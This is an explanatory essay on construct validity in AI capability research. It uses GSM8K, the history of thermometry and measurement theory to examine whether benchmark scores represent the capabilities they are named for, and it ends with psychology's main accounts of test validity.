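# Construct validity in AI capability research: whether measured proxies represent the quantities they are named for

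## What is the gap between a benchmark score and a capability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is a quantity that a theory names but nobody observes directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. Psychologists introduced the term "construct validity" in the 1950s to deal with tests of traits that they had no independent way of checking. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has the same problem. Researchers make claims about a model's reasoning ability, the difficulty of a task or the speed of progress, but they record proxies, which are quantities that stand in for these constructs, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly or the minutes a person needed for a task. They therefore need to argue that each proxy reflects its construct.

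Many of these proxies come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (the items), with a rule for scoring each response and a way to combine the scores into one number, usually the percentage correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In one item, a woman bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and sixteen people share them equally, so each person gets six. The problems take two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the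 task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part.

### Score, performance, capability and law

Someone who cites a GSM8K result may be talking about any of four things. The score is the number, say 80%. The performance is the behaviour the score summarises, meaning what the model wrote in response to these items, with this prompt and this much space to work out its answers. The capability is the ability people attribute the performance to, here mathematical reasoning. The law is a general statement about that ability, for example that mathematical reasoning grows with model size. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. Kearns adds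 that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark, and want to know whether the system can do mathematics.

A benchmark score leaves out most of what a model did on the test. GSM8K results depend only on the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues in which language models often did this, and questions how far mathematics benchmarks of any difficulty test mathematical reasoning. Two models with the same percentage may also have solved different problems. Some statistical methods for analyzing test results give more weight to items that separate strong from weak test takers, so they can assign different abilities to two models with equal scores. Jo and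 Wilson (2025), in *Position*, conclude more generally that a benchmark result is an inference about capability. That inference depends on a theory of what being capable at the task means, which evaluators usually leave unstated.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use linguistics' distinction between performance and competence to relate performance to capability. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or panic and perform badly despite knowing the material.

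Test conditions make a large difference to language models too. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to write out its working before it answered, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. A model of the same size trained to give the final answer straight away solved 5.2%. Someone who saw only the lower figure would have concluded that such models could do almost none of this mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose 2025 result Millière and Rathkopf cite, raised scores on difficult mathematics and science benchmarks by letting a model write more before answering. Failure under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence of inability. Success can also mislead, because a capability extends beyond the items on the test. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, a system with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent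 at addition, because it could not handle a sum outside the table.

The law adds a further step that can go wrong, as an example from GSM8K shows. Cobbe and colleagues compared models of several sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and found that larger ones scored higher. Assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of size, they extrapolated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times the size of their largest. Two years later Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, reached 81.5% with 2.6 billion parameters, nearly four million times fewer. They used GPT-3.5, a much larger model, to generate 12.3 million problems in the style of the GSM8K training set, with solutions written as computer code. Training on these raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a second model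 of the same size, which picked the best of several candidate answers, raised the score to 81.5%.

Cobbe and colleagues described the extrapolation as naive, and it held the training data fixed, so it would be unfair to call it a failed forecast. They also found in the same paper that a verifier, a second model that ranks candidate answers, raised scores about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. But the episode is evidence against reading the fitted line as a law about mathematical reasoning. That ability may never have needed so many parameters, or training on millions of similar exercises may have raised the score more than the ability. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to scaling laws, which are more carefully fitted formulas relating performance to model size.

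### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. A reliable test gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it or swaps in an equivalent set of questions. Validity concerns whether the result means what people take it to mean, and a highly reliable test can still lack it entirely.

Suppose an evaluator writes two versions of a mathematics test, both in English so convoluted that success depends almost entirely on understanding the sentences. Five models take both versions. Because the example is invented, it can include a column for each model's actual reasoning ability on a scale from 0 to 100, which no real evaluator would have.

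| Model | Actual reasoning ability | Score, version 1 | Score, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 31 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 39 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 61 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 69 |

The two versions correlate at 0.998, which is excellent reliability for a test, but the correlation between either version and reasoning ability is exactly zero. Model C is the best reasoner but scores in the middle, ten points below model D, which is one of the two worst reasoners. Adding more versions of the same kind would only measure more precisely how well each model handles convoluted English.

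Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, shows why this can happen. It treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The word "true" is misleading here. θ is the value to which the average of repeated scores converges, and nothing in the equation makes it a measure of the intended construct. According to Jo and Wilson, the bare equation also fits AI systems poorly, because their errors are often systematic. They write the score on item *i* as

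φ<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub> + s(x<sub>i</sub>) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε<sub>i</sub>

where s is a shift due to the phrasing of the item, r a shift due to settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and g a shift due to context, such as standing instructions to the model. An evaluator who keeps the phrasing, settings and context fixed gets the same shifts every time. They never show up as noise, and the test looks reliable.

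The usual error bars have the same limitation. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319), or about 1.1 percentage points. This reflects uncertainty about how the model would do on more problems of the same kind, but not about whether those problems measure mathematical reasoning.

Reliability still matters because it limits how strongly a score can correlate with any other quantity. In classical test theory, that correlation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with its construct at 0.7 at most.

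### Underrepresentation and irrelevant variance

*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, by the psychologist Messick, named two major threats to construct validity in 1995. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick described part of the latter as "excess reliable variance", which the tangled English produced in the example above. Both threats are present in every assessment, and a single test can suffer badly from both.

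GSM8K obviously underrepresents mathematical reasoning because it requires no concepts beyond early algebra and its scoring rule gives no credit for a proof. Other cases are harder to spot. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American competition that forbids calculators. Questions on such an exam use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model does with larger numbers, which language models handle worse.

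Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers score below what they know. Arithmetic slips similarly lowered scores on GSM8K, and Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator to reduce them. Irrelevant easiness arises when the format gives away clues or some test takers are already familiar with the material. A language model may have seen the test questions themselves in its training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) found drops in accuracy of up to 8% for some models on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, though little or none for the leading models.

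Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the construct, and people disagree about what a construct includes. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet the American standards for mathematics teaching counted it as part of a broader "mathematical power". Reading comprehension is similarly ambiguous in GSM8K, where Cobbe and colleagues say the difficulty lies in both reading a question properly and reasoning through the steps. Reading is part of the ability to solve word problems, but it contaminates a measure of logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues accordingly judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but want more clarity when its scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning.

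An evaluator therefore needs a definition before deciding what a test omits or wrongly includes. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe how social scientists turn a broad "background" concept into an explicit "systematized" one before building an instrument to measure it. They find that much of machine learning appears to skip this step and go straight from the broad concept to the instrument.

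### The quantities at issue and who relies on them

Ability is only one of the quantities for which AI research needs proxies.

| Quantity | Typical proxy | What the proxy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Percentage of benchmark items correct | Whether the items cover the ability and little else |
| Difficulty | Share of models that fail a task, or the time a skilled person takes | Whether tasks that are slow for people are hard for AI systems |
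| Scale | Number of parameters, or amount of computation in training | Whether models with equal counts are equal in the respect that matters |
| Rate of progress | Change in the best score per year | Whether a point means the same at the start and at the end |

The "time horizon", a widely cited summary of what AI agents can do, is based on human working time. Scale is a design choice, though it can look like the safest measure because engineers can count parameters exactly. Kearns warns that statistical estimates of capability can accidentally become measures of size.

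Measured rates of progress are especially sensitive to the choice of test. Liu and colleagues measured 97.0% on GSM8K for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so later models could gain at most three points. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the mathematical ability of the same version at −1.85 and that of Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, at above 1.5, with standard errors or margins of around 0.2. Mathematics looks nearly solved in 2023 on GSM8K, but the ability estimates show a large gain since then. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) lists GSM8K among the relatively simple benchmarks, on which many reasoning models exceed 80–90%.

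Forecasters extend such trends to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, so any error in the pace the proxy shows carries over into their estimates. AI laboratories rely on the inference for safety. Their policies tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and their evaluators must decide from test results whether a model has those capabilities. The panicking student is the more worrying case here, because a model that fails a test because of the test conditions may still succeed when someone else uses it.

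The inference also has legal force in the European Union. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the class with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Article 51* says are to be evaluated with technical tools and methodologies, including benchmarks. The Act as adopted in 2024 also presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which makes computation a legal proxy for capability. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes to identify high-impact capabilities with a summary measure extracted from many benchmarks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and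 systemic risk.

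## How can anyone check a measure of a quantity that cannot be observed directly?

To show that a benchmark predicts a capability well, an evaluator seems to need values of the capability to compare with the benchmark scores, and nobody has them. Philosophers of science have discussed this problem mostly for temperature. People could always feel that one thing was hotter than another, but the makers of the first thermometers had no known temperatures to check their instruments against.

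In a 2004 book on the history of thermometry, the philosopher Hasok Chang broke the difficulty into four steps. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, gives them roughly as follows:

1. We want to measure a quantity X.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe.
3. The inference requires a law that gives X as a function of Y, X = f(Y).
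4. We cannot discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would require values of both Y and X.

For a mercury thermometer, X is the temperature and Y is the height of the mercury. For a benchmark, X might be reasoning ability and Y the percentage of items correct. Chang calls this the problem of nomic (lawlike) measurement, and other philosophers call it the problem of coordination. "Bridge problem" is a plainer name, since f is used to infer the theoretical quantity from the measured number.

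Step 4 holds only while nobody has an independent measure of X. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, a physicist can calibrate a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which works on a different principle. It is harder to explain how anyone came to trust the first instrument.

### Why thermometers disagreed

A thermometer maker marked the level of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. Equal parts amount to a choice of f, namely that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Chang's book compares the readings of three thermometers made this way:

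| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Three thermometers filled with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 °C because the maker set them to agree there. They differ in between because the liquids' rates of expansion change differently as they warm. At most one of the three liquids can expand evenly, and the readings alone are not enough to tell which, if any, does. Water is worse because it contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so near freezing a water thermometer puts even the order of temperatures wrong.

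In 1772 the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures without relying on a thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° must mix to 50°, and that other proportions would give other temperatures he could calculate. Of the thermometers filled with different liquids, the mercury one came closest to his calculations. In a mixture that should have been at 40°, mercury read 38.6°, alcohol 33.7° and water 19.2°.

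But De Luc's calculation assumes that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and checking that requires a thermometer. Later scientists who thought of heat as a fluid, "caloric", rejected his assumption but disagreed about how to correct it. John Dalton argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued that they must be cooler. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used a caloric theory to derive that a gas expands evenly with temperature. Physicists later abandoned caloric, so his derivation could not establish this either.

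### Regnault's test

The French physicist Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, used a less demanding test. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another, a property he called comparability. Testing for comparability requires only thermometer readings, without knowing the true temperatures or relying on a theory of heat. But the test assumes that a real property has a single value in a given situation, which Chang regards as a principle that neither logic nor experience can justify.

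Mercury thermometers failed to agree with each other because their glass also expands when heated, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers that Regnault filled with air at different densities agreed much better, staying within about 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C.

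Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that this test did not prove the air thermometer correct, because all air thermometers might share the same error. The test would also have been inconclusive if two types had passed but disagreed with each other, or if every type had failed. It is in effect a test of reliability, and the two invented mathematics tests in convoluted English would have passed it easily.

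Air later lost its advantage over other gases in thermometers. According to *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter from an early twentieth-century textbook, Regnault found that air and hydrogen thermometers agreed to within 0.2 °C and attributed the remaining differences to experimental error. Chappuis then made more precise measurements and found small systematic differences between gases. At 25 °C, for example, a nitrogen thermometer read 0.011 °C higher than a hydrogen one. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures chose hydrogen as its standard.

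### Can a definition close the gap?

The physicist Ernst Mach, in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, denied that there was a true f. He argued that hot and cold states exist in nature, but temperatures are numbers that people assign to them by convention. The convention consists of using volume as the indicator, choosing a substance, and choosing a rule that matches numbers to volumes.

Mach illustrated the last part with Dalton's temperature scale. On the usual gas scale, each degree adds the same amount to the pressure of a gas held at constant volume, so the pressure would reach zero at about −273 °C. On Dalton's scale, every ten degrees multiplies the pressure by 1.0179. Repeatedly dividing the pressure by 1.0179 never brings it to zero, so the scale has no lowest temperature. Mach considered Dalton's rule admissible and concluded that people should not mistake properties of the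 numbers for properties of heat.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called some rules for using measurement terms coordinative definitions. His example was the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when someone moves it. A force might stretch every object equally, and no measurement could reveal it. Reichenbach therefore treated the statement as a rule for using the word "length", neither true nor false.

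*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) argues against conventionalism that experiments constrain the choice of measurement standards and that standards improve gradually. For example, the designers of today's atomic time scale kept it compatible with older astronomical scales while greatly reducing the uncertainty, and conventionalists have trouble explaining why that counts as progress. Choosing between metres and inches is a harmless convention, but if the choice of thermometer were equally arbitrary, Regnault's experiments would have been pointless.

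Another physicist, Percy Bridgman, proposed in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it, a view now known as operationalism. In his own experiments, he had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which all existing gauges broke down, leaving him with a concept and no way to measure it. Under operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light pulses are strictly two different concepts. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both as long as the results agree wherever both methods work.

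The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that defining a quantity by its measurement procedure makes the procedure automatically valid, which is a problem because nobody can then sensibly ask whether it measures the right thing. A strict operationalist could safely say that GSM8K measures whatever GSM8K measures, but that would give no reason to expect anything of the same model on another mathematics test. Bridgman later conceded that his original statement went too far when taken out of context.

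The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that a separate concept for every procedure would fragment science. In his account, "bridge principles" connect the entities of a theory with things scientists can already observe or measure. In the theory of gases, one such principle makes temperature proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. A single concept can have many bridge principles. Hempel pictured concepts as knots in a network of laws, much like the nomological networks that psychologists use to interpret tests. As the network grows, scientists may revise the procedure they first used to measure a quantity.

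This account can explain how a measure could be wrong, which operationalism cannot. It is less helpful at the start, when there are few laws to connect. An experiment also tests many principles together, so when a prediction fails, we cannot tell which one is wrong.

### Improving a measure without a secure starting point

Chang's own answer is epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one and may also correct it. Thermometry began with bodily sensation. People noticed that fluids tend to expand when things feel hotter, and they built thermoscopes, instruments that show which of two things is hotter but give no numbers. They had reason to trust a thermoscope because it mostly agreed with sensation, but they could then use it to correct sensation. For example, a cave can feel warmer in winter than in summer, while a thermoscope shows the opposite. Thermometers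 added numbers, and Regnault used their readings to find faults in thermometers.

Repeated correction can improve a measurement even when the starting point is imperfect, as a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced shows. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment. Suppose the mixture would be at 40° without the vessel's influence, and the vessel has a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50°, the first reading is 41°, the second 40.1° and the third 40.01°.

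Iteration does not always converge so neatly, and Chang does not claim that it leads to the truth. NYU's notes quote his view that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", since nobody can compare a measurement with reality directly. He judges progress by qualities such as precision, consistency and explanatory power. The risk is that several poor measures may support one another. In the late eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of furnaces from how much clay shrank in them. Chang writes that each of the rival standards Wedgwood's critics preferred was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

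Agreement between methods of measurement is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random motion of tiny particles suspended in a fluid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the charge of the electron, which he measured with drops of oil in an experiment where that random motion was only a source of noise. Other physicists used the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different theories and gave similar values. Isaac takes this as strong evidence that the value reflects an objective feature of the world, even if scientists later revise their description of that feature.

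By this standard Regnault's evidence was fairly weak, because all his air thermometers relied on the same f. Agreement between two benchmarks is similarly weak evidence if both use multiple-choice questions from the same textbooks.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that scientists cannot settle what a quantity is before they settle what counts as measuring it, or vice versa, so they refine both answers together. Eran Tal and others have developed a model-based account of how this works in practice. They distinguish an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object being measured. Scientists need a model of the instrument, the object and their surroundings to infer the outcome from the indication, so the same indications can lead to different outcomes under different models.

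Atomic clocks are Tal's main example. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom at absolute zero, a temperature no laboratory can reach. Physicists therefore calculate how far a real clock differs from the ideal one and correct for the difference. They combine the readings of many clocks into a world standard, giving more weight to clocks that have been more stable.

On this account, the model must fit what scientists know about the quantity from other sources, which helps to show that they are measuring the intended quantity. The outcomes must also agree across instruments, environments and models, so that they do not merely reflect the peculiarities of one set-up.

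On this account, a benchmark score is only an indication. Jo and Wilson's equation, which has separate shifts for phrasing, settings and context, is part of a model that could turn the score into an outcome. But AI evaluators have no theory of reasoning ability as developed as the well-tested physics that clock designers use to calculate their corrections. Psychology has a similar difficulty. Kellen, in *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology*, blames the field's slow progress partly on its failure to acknowledge the coordination problem. Tal doubts that repeated refinement can stabilize measures of well-being as it did measures of physical quantities, partly because ethical considerations affect what measures of well-being should include.

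### What the numbers on a scale mean

Even an evaluator who is sure that a test measures the right quantity must still decide what its numbers say about that quantity. The representational theory of measurement, which Patrick Suppes and others developed in the mid-twentieth century, treats a scale as a mapping from objects to numbers that preserves relations among the objects. Take a set of rods and write φ(a) for the number assigned to rod a. A scale of length should satisfy two conditions:

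- φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b;
- φ(a and b laid end to end) = φ(a) + φ(b).

If only the first condition holds, the numbers show which rod is longer but not by how much. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how all the numbers can be changed without losing information about the objects. Three of his scale types matter most here.

| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Example | What has meaning |
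|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Order |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius | Order and the relative size of differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, mass, kelvin | All of these, and ratios of values |

Celsius is an interval scale, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

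### Exponential or linear growth?

Suppose the best AI systems of four successive years score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test. The next table lists these scores, their base-2 logarithms, and the values of another increasing function, 2 − 2/x, where x is the score.

| Year | Score x | log<sub>2</sub> x | 2 − 2/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.75 |

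The scores grow exponentially, the logarithms grow linearly, and the last column levels off towards 2. All three put the systems in the same order. If the scores record only how the systems rank in ability, the three columns measure ability equally well, and there is no fact about whether it grew exponentially or linearly. A forecast need not depend on the choice of column, because predicting a score of 16 in year 5 is the same as predicting a logarithm of 4. But a claim that progress in the ability is speeding up does depend on that choice.

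The question has an answer on an interval scale, where the only permitted changes are multiplying all the scores by a positive number and adding a constant. These changes cannot turn the first column into the second, because the gaps between successive scores are 1, 2 and 4, and each gap would still be twice the one before. Claiming that ability itself doubles every year requires a ratio scale. Adding 10 to the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 11, 12, 14 and 18, which have the same gaps but do not double.

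Describing growth in ability as linear or accelerating requires assuming that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Describing ability as doubling also requires assuming that a score of zero represents no ability. Neither assumption follows from the recorded quantity alone. The number of correct answers is an exact count, and human working time measures duration on a ratio scale, but this does not make either one a ratio scale of ability or of difficulty for AI.

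People can add lengths physically by laying equal rods end to end and counting them. Nobody knows how to add two reasoning abilities this way, and psychologists had the same problem with sensations. In 1860 Gustav Fechner assumed that every just noticeable difference between two stimuli, such as two sounds, is an equal step in sensation. On that assumption, sensation grows linearly with the logarithm of the stimulus, a relationship called Fechner's law. The physicist Norman Campbell objected that psychologists had only shown how to order sensations, and that order does not justify sums and ratios. Fechner's law does depend on his assumption, since a different rule for which steps are equal would produce a different curve from the same observations.

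In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that scientists can sometimes establish equal steps without adding anything together. Their method, conjoint measurement, uses two factors that jointly affect a third quantity. If two successive steps up in factor A each have the same effect as a given step up in factor B, the two steps in A are equal. The steps must still match when the experimenter starts from other levels of B, so the data can contradict the assumption that the effects of the two factors add.

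The Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse tests, assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the test taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. The philosopher and psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists have not seriously tested whether mental attributes are quantities. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that models of this type do provide such a test, since responses may fail to fit them.

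Different scales of ability can fit the same data equally well. Suppose the base-2 logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty, and four systems have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If an evaluator instead sets the odds equal to ability divided by difficulty, the abilities become 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the predictions for every item stay the same. To choose between the scales, the evaluator needs a reason to count either equal differences or equal ratios as equal steps in ability, such as a well-supported law that connects ability to some other quantity. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, looked for such a reason when he used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular thermometer.

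## What makes a test of a capability valid?

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests have an obvious outside standard. An employer can check whether a test for applicants predicts how well they do the job, and a teacher can check whether a spelling test fairly samples the words pupils should know. A test of anxiety has no such standard, since no single outcome or list of contents fully defines the trait. The committee used the term "construct validity" for the kind of validity such a test needs.

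Psychologists have developed three main accounts of construct validity, based on how scores relate to other measures, the argument for interpreting the scores a certain way, or what causes the scores. Suppose a developer writes 600 puzzles, a mix of number sequences to continue, syllogisms and planning problems. A language model solves 85% of them, and the developer concludes that the model is good at reasoning. The developer would need different evidence for that conclusion under each account.

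### A place in a network of laws

Two members of the committee, Cronbach and Meehl, gave the earliest account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Like Hempel, they held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws, which they called a nomological network. At least some of the laws, such as "anxiety makes people's palms sweat", must involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against the network. To validate a test of anxiety, a psychologist adds to the network the claim that the test measures anxiety, derives predictions about the scores and checks them.

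In an invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity members' ratings of the students' tenseness, which is convergent evidence that the test measures anxiety. If it measured ambition, the scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do. This discriminant evidence makes ambition a much less likely interpretation.

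Such correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variance in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires creative thinking, creativity might account for at least 36% of the variance, which would put its share between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl considered the lower limit tentative, because the test and the laboratory problem might have something other than creativity in common.

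The network account can explain how a test becomes more trustworthy than the standard its makers first used to check it, as thermometers became more trustworthy than sensation. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and look for what was holding back the child's schoolwork or distorting the teachers' judgment.

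A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the study may not have tested the prediction properly. Researchers may revise the theory, but that redefines the construct, so they need new data to test it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists use networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

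The developer of the puzzle benchmark would have to write down, before looking at the scores, how reasoning should relate to other abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) takes two examples from psychology, that reasoning should rise with working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information in the mind) and should be independent of emotional intelligence. The developer would then give many models the puzzles, another team's reasoning test, and tests of the other two abilities. If the puzzle scores correlated at 0.7 with emotional intelligence, the benchmark might partly measure something else, such as skill at following instructions, or the expectation might be wrong for language models.

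### An argument for each use

Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take, not a property of the test itself. The evidence can come from the content of the items, how test takers arrive at their answers, how the items relate to one another, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of using the test. Cronbach and Meehl had already made part of this argument when they wrote that one "does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

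Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, made the idea more practical. On his approach, an evaluator writes out the proposed interpretation and use of a score as a series of inferences, states the assumptions behind each, and supports them with evidence. More ambitious claims need more evidence. For the puzzle benchmark, the series might be:

1. The answers that the benchmark counts as correct are correct.
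2. The model would solve about 85% of other puzzles of the same kinds.
3. It solves them by reasoning and does not just recall similar puzzles.
4. It would also reason well in legal research.
5. A law firm should let it draft memos.

A fresh sample of puzzles could support the second step but would provide almost no evidence about the fourth. Only the developer's claim about reasoning depends on the third step. The firm might not need that step, because it could try the model on its own past requests and have lawyers grade the memos.

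This approach is attractive because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example of a skipped step. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built the tools, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

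Reynolds adds that good evidence for each of two steps does not always support the whole path. A developer may show that a model answers questions about legal texts it is given, and a firm may show that its lawyers catch most errors in a sample of AI-drafted memos. Both studies may be sound, but neither shows that the model's score predicts the quality of the memos. Reynolds thinks that Kane's approach can already handle this problem, but that evaluators need a systematic way to find it, because different organisations often produce the studies separately.

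### A cause of the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives two conditions for a test to measure what it should: the attribute being tested must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the scores. Borsboom's earlier dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes the case at greater length.

Much of the case is against defining validity by correlations. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a weighing scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the electrical discharge and its distance from the observer, but an instrument that measures one does not measure the other. Conversely, an accurate ruler measures length even in a set of equally long rods, where there is no variation in length for its readings to correlate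 with.

Borsboom also doubts that a network can single out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever is associated with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other attributes also fit the description. Networks in physics may be detailed enough to avoid this problem, but he calls what psychologists have "nomological sketchwork". In his terms, a network can give a word meaning, but measurement also requires the word to refer to an attribute in the world.

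On this view, validity is a property of a test, and validation is the process of finding out whether the test has it. A test either measures an attribute or does not, and how precisely it does so is a separate question. The causal claim is about differences between people. Borsboom thinks that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores, but not that John's intelligence causes John's score.

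The developer of the puzzle benchmark would therefore need evidence that models differ in some real attribute worth calling reasoning, and that these differences cause the differences in scores. One way to look for this evidence would be to find the internal components that carry out steps of inference, disable them, and check whether scores fall on all three kinds of puzzle while other abilities, such as recalling facts, remain intact. If two models solve the same puzzles by quite different means, the difference between their scores might not reflect any single attribute, even if the benchmark correlates well with other tests.

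### Which account suits language models?

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought construct validity to the study of fairness in machine learning in 2021. They pointed out that a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending measures a construct, often through a proxy such as later arrests. Arrests also depend on where police patrol, so people who seem to disagree about whether the system is fair may really disagree about whether it measures reoffending.

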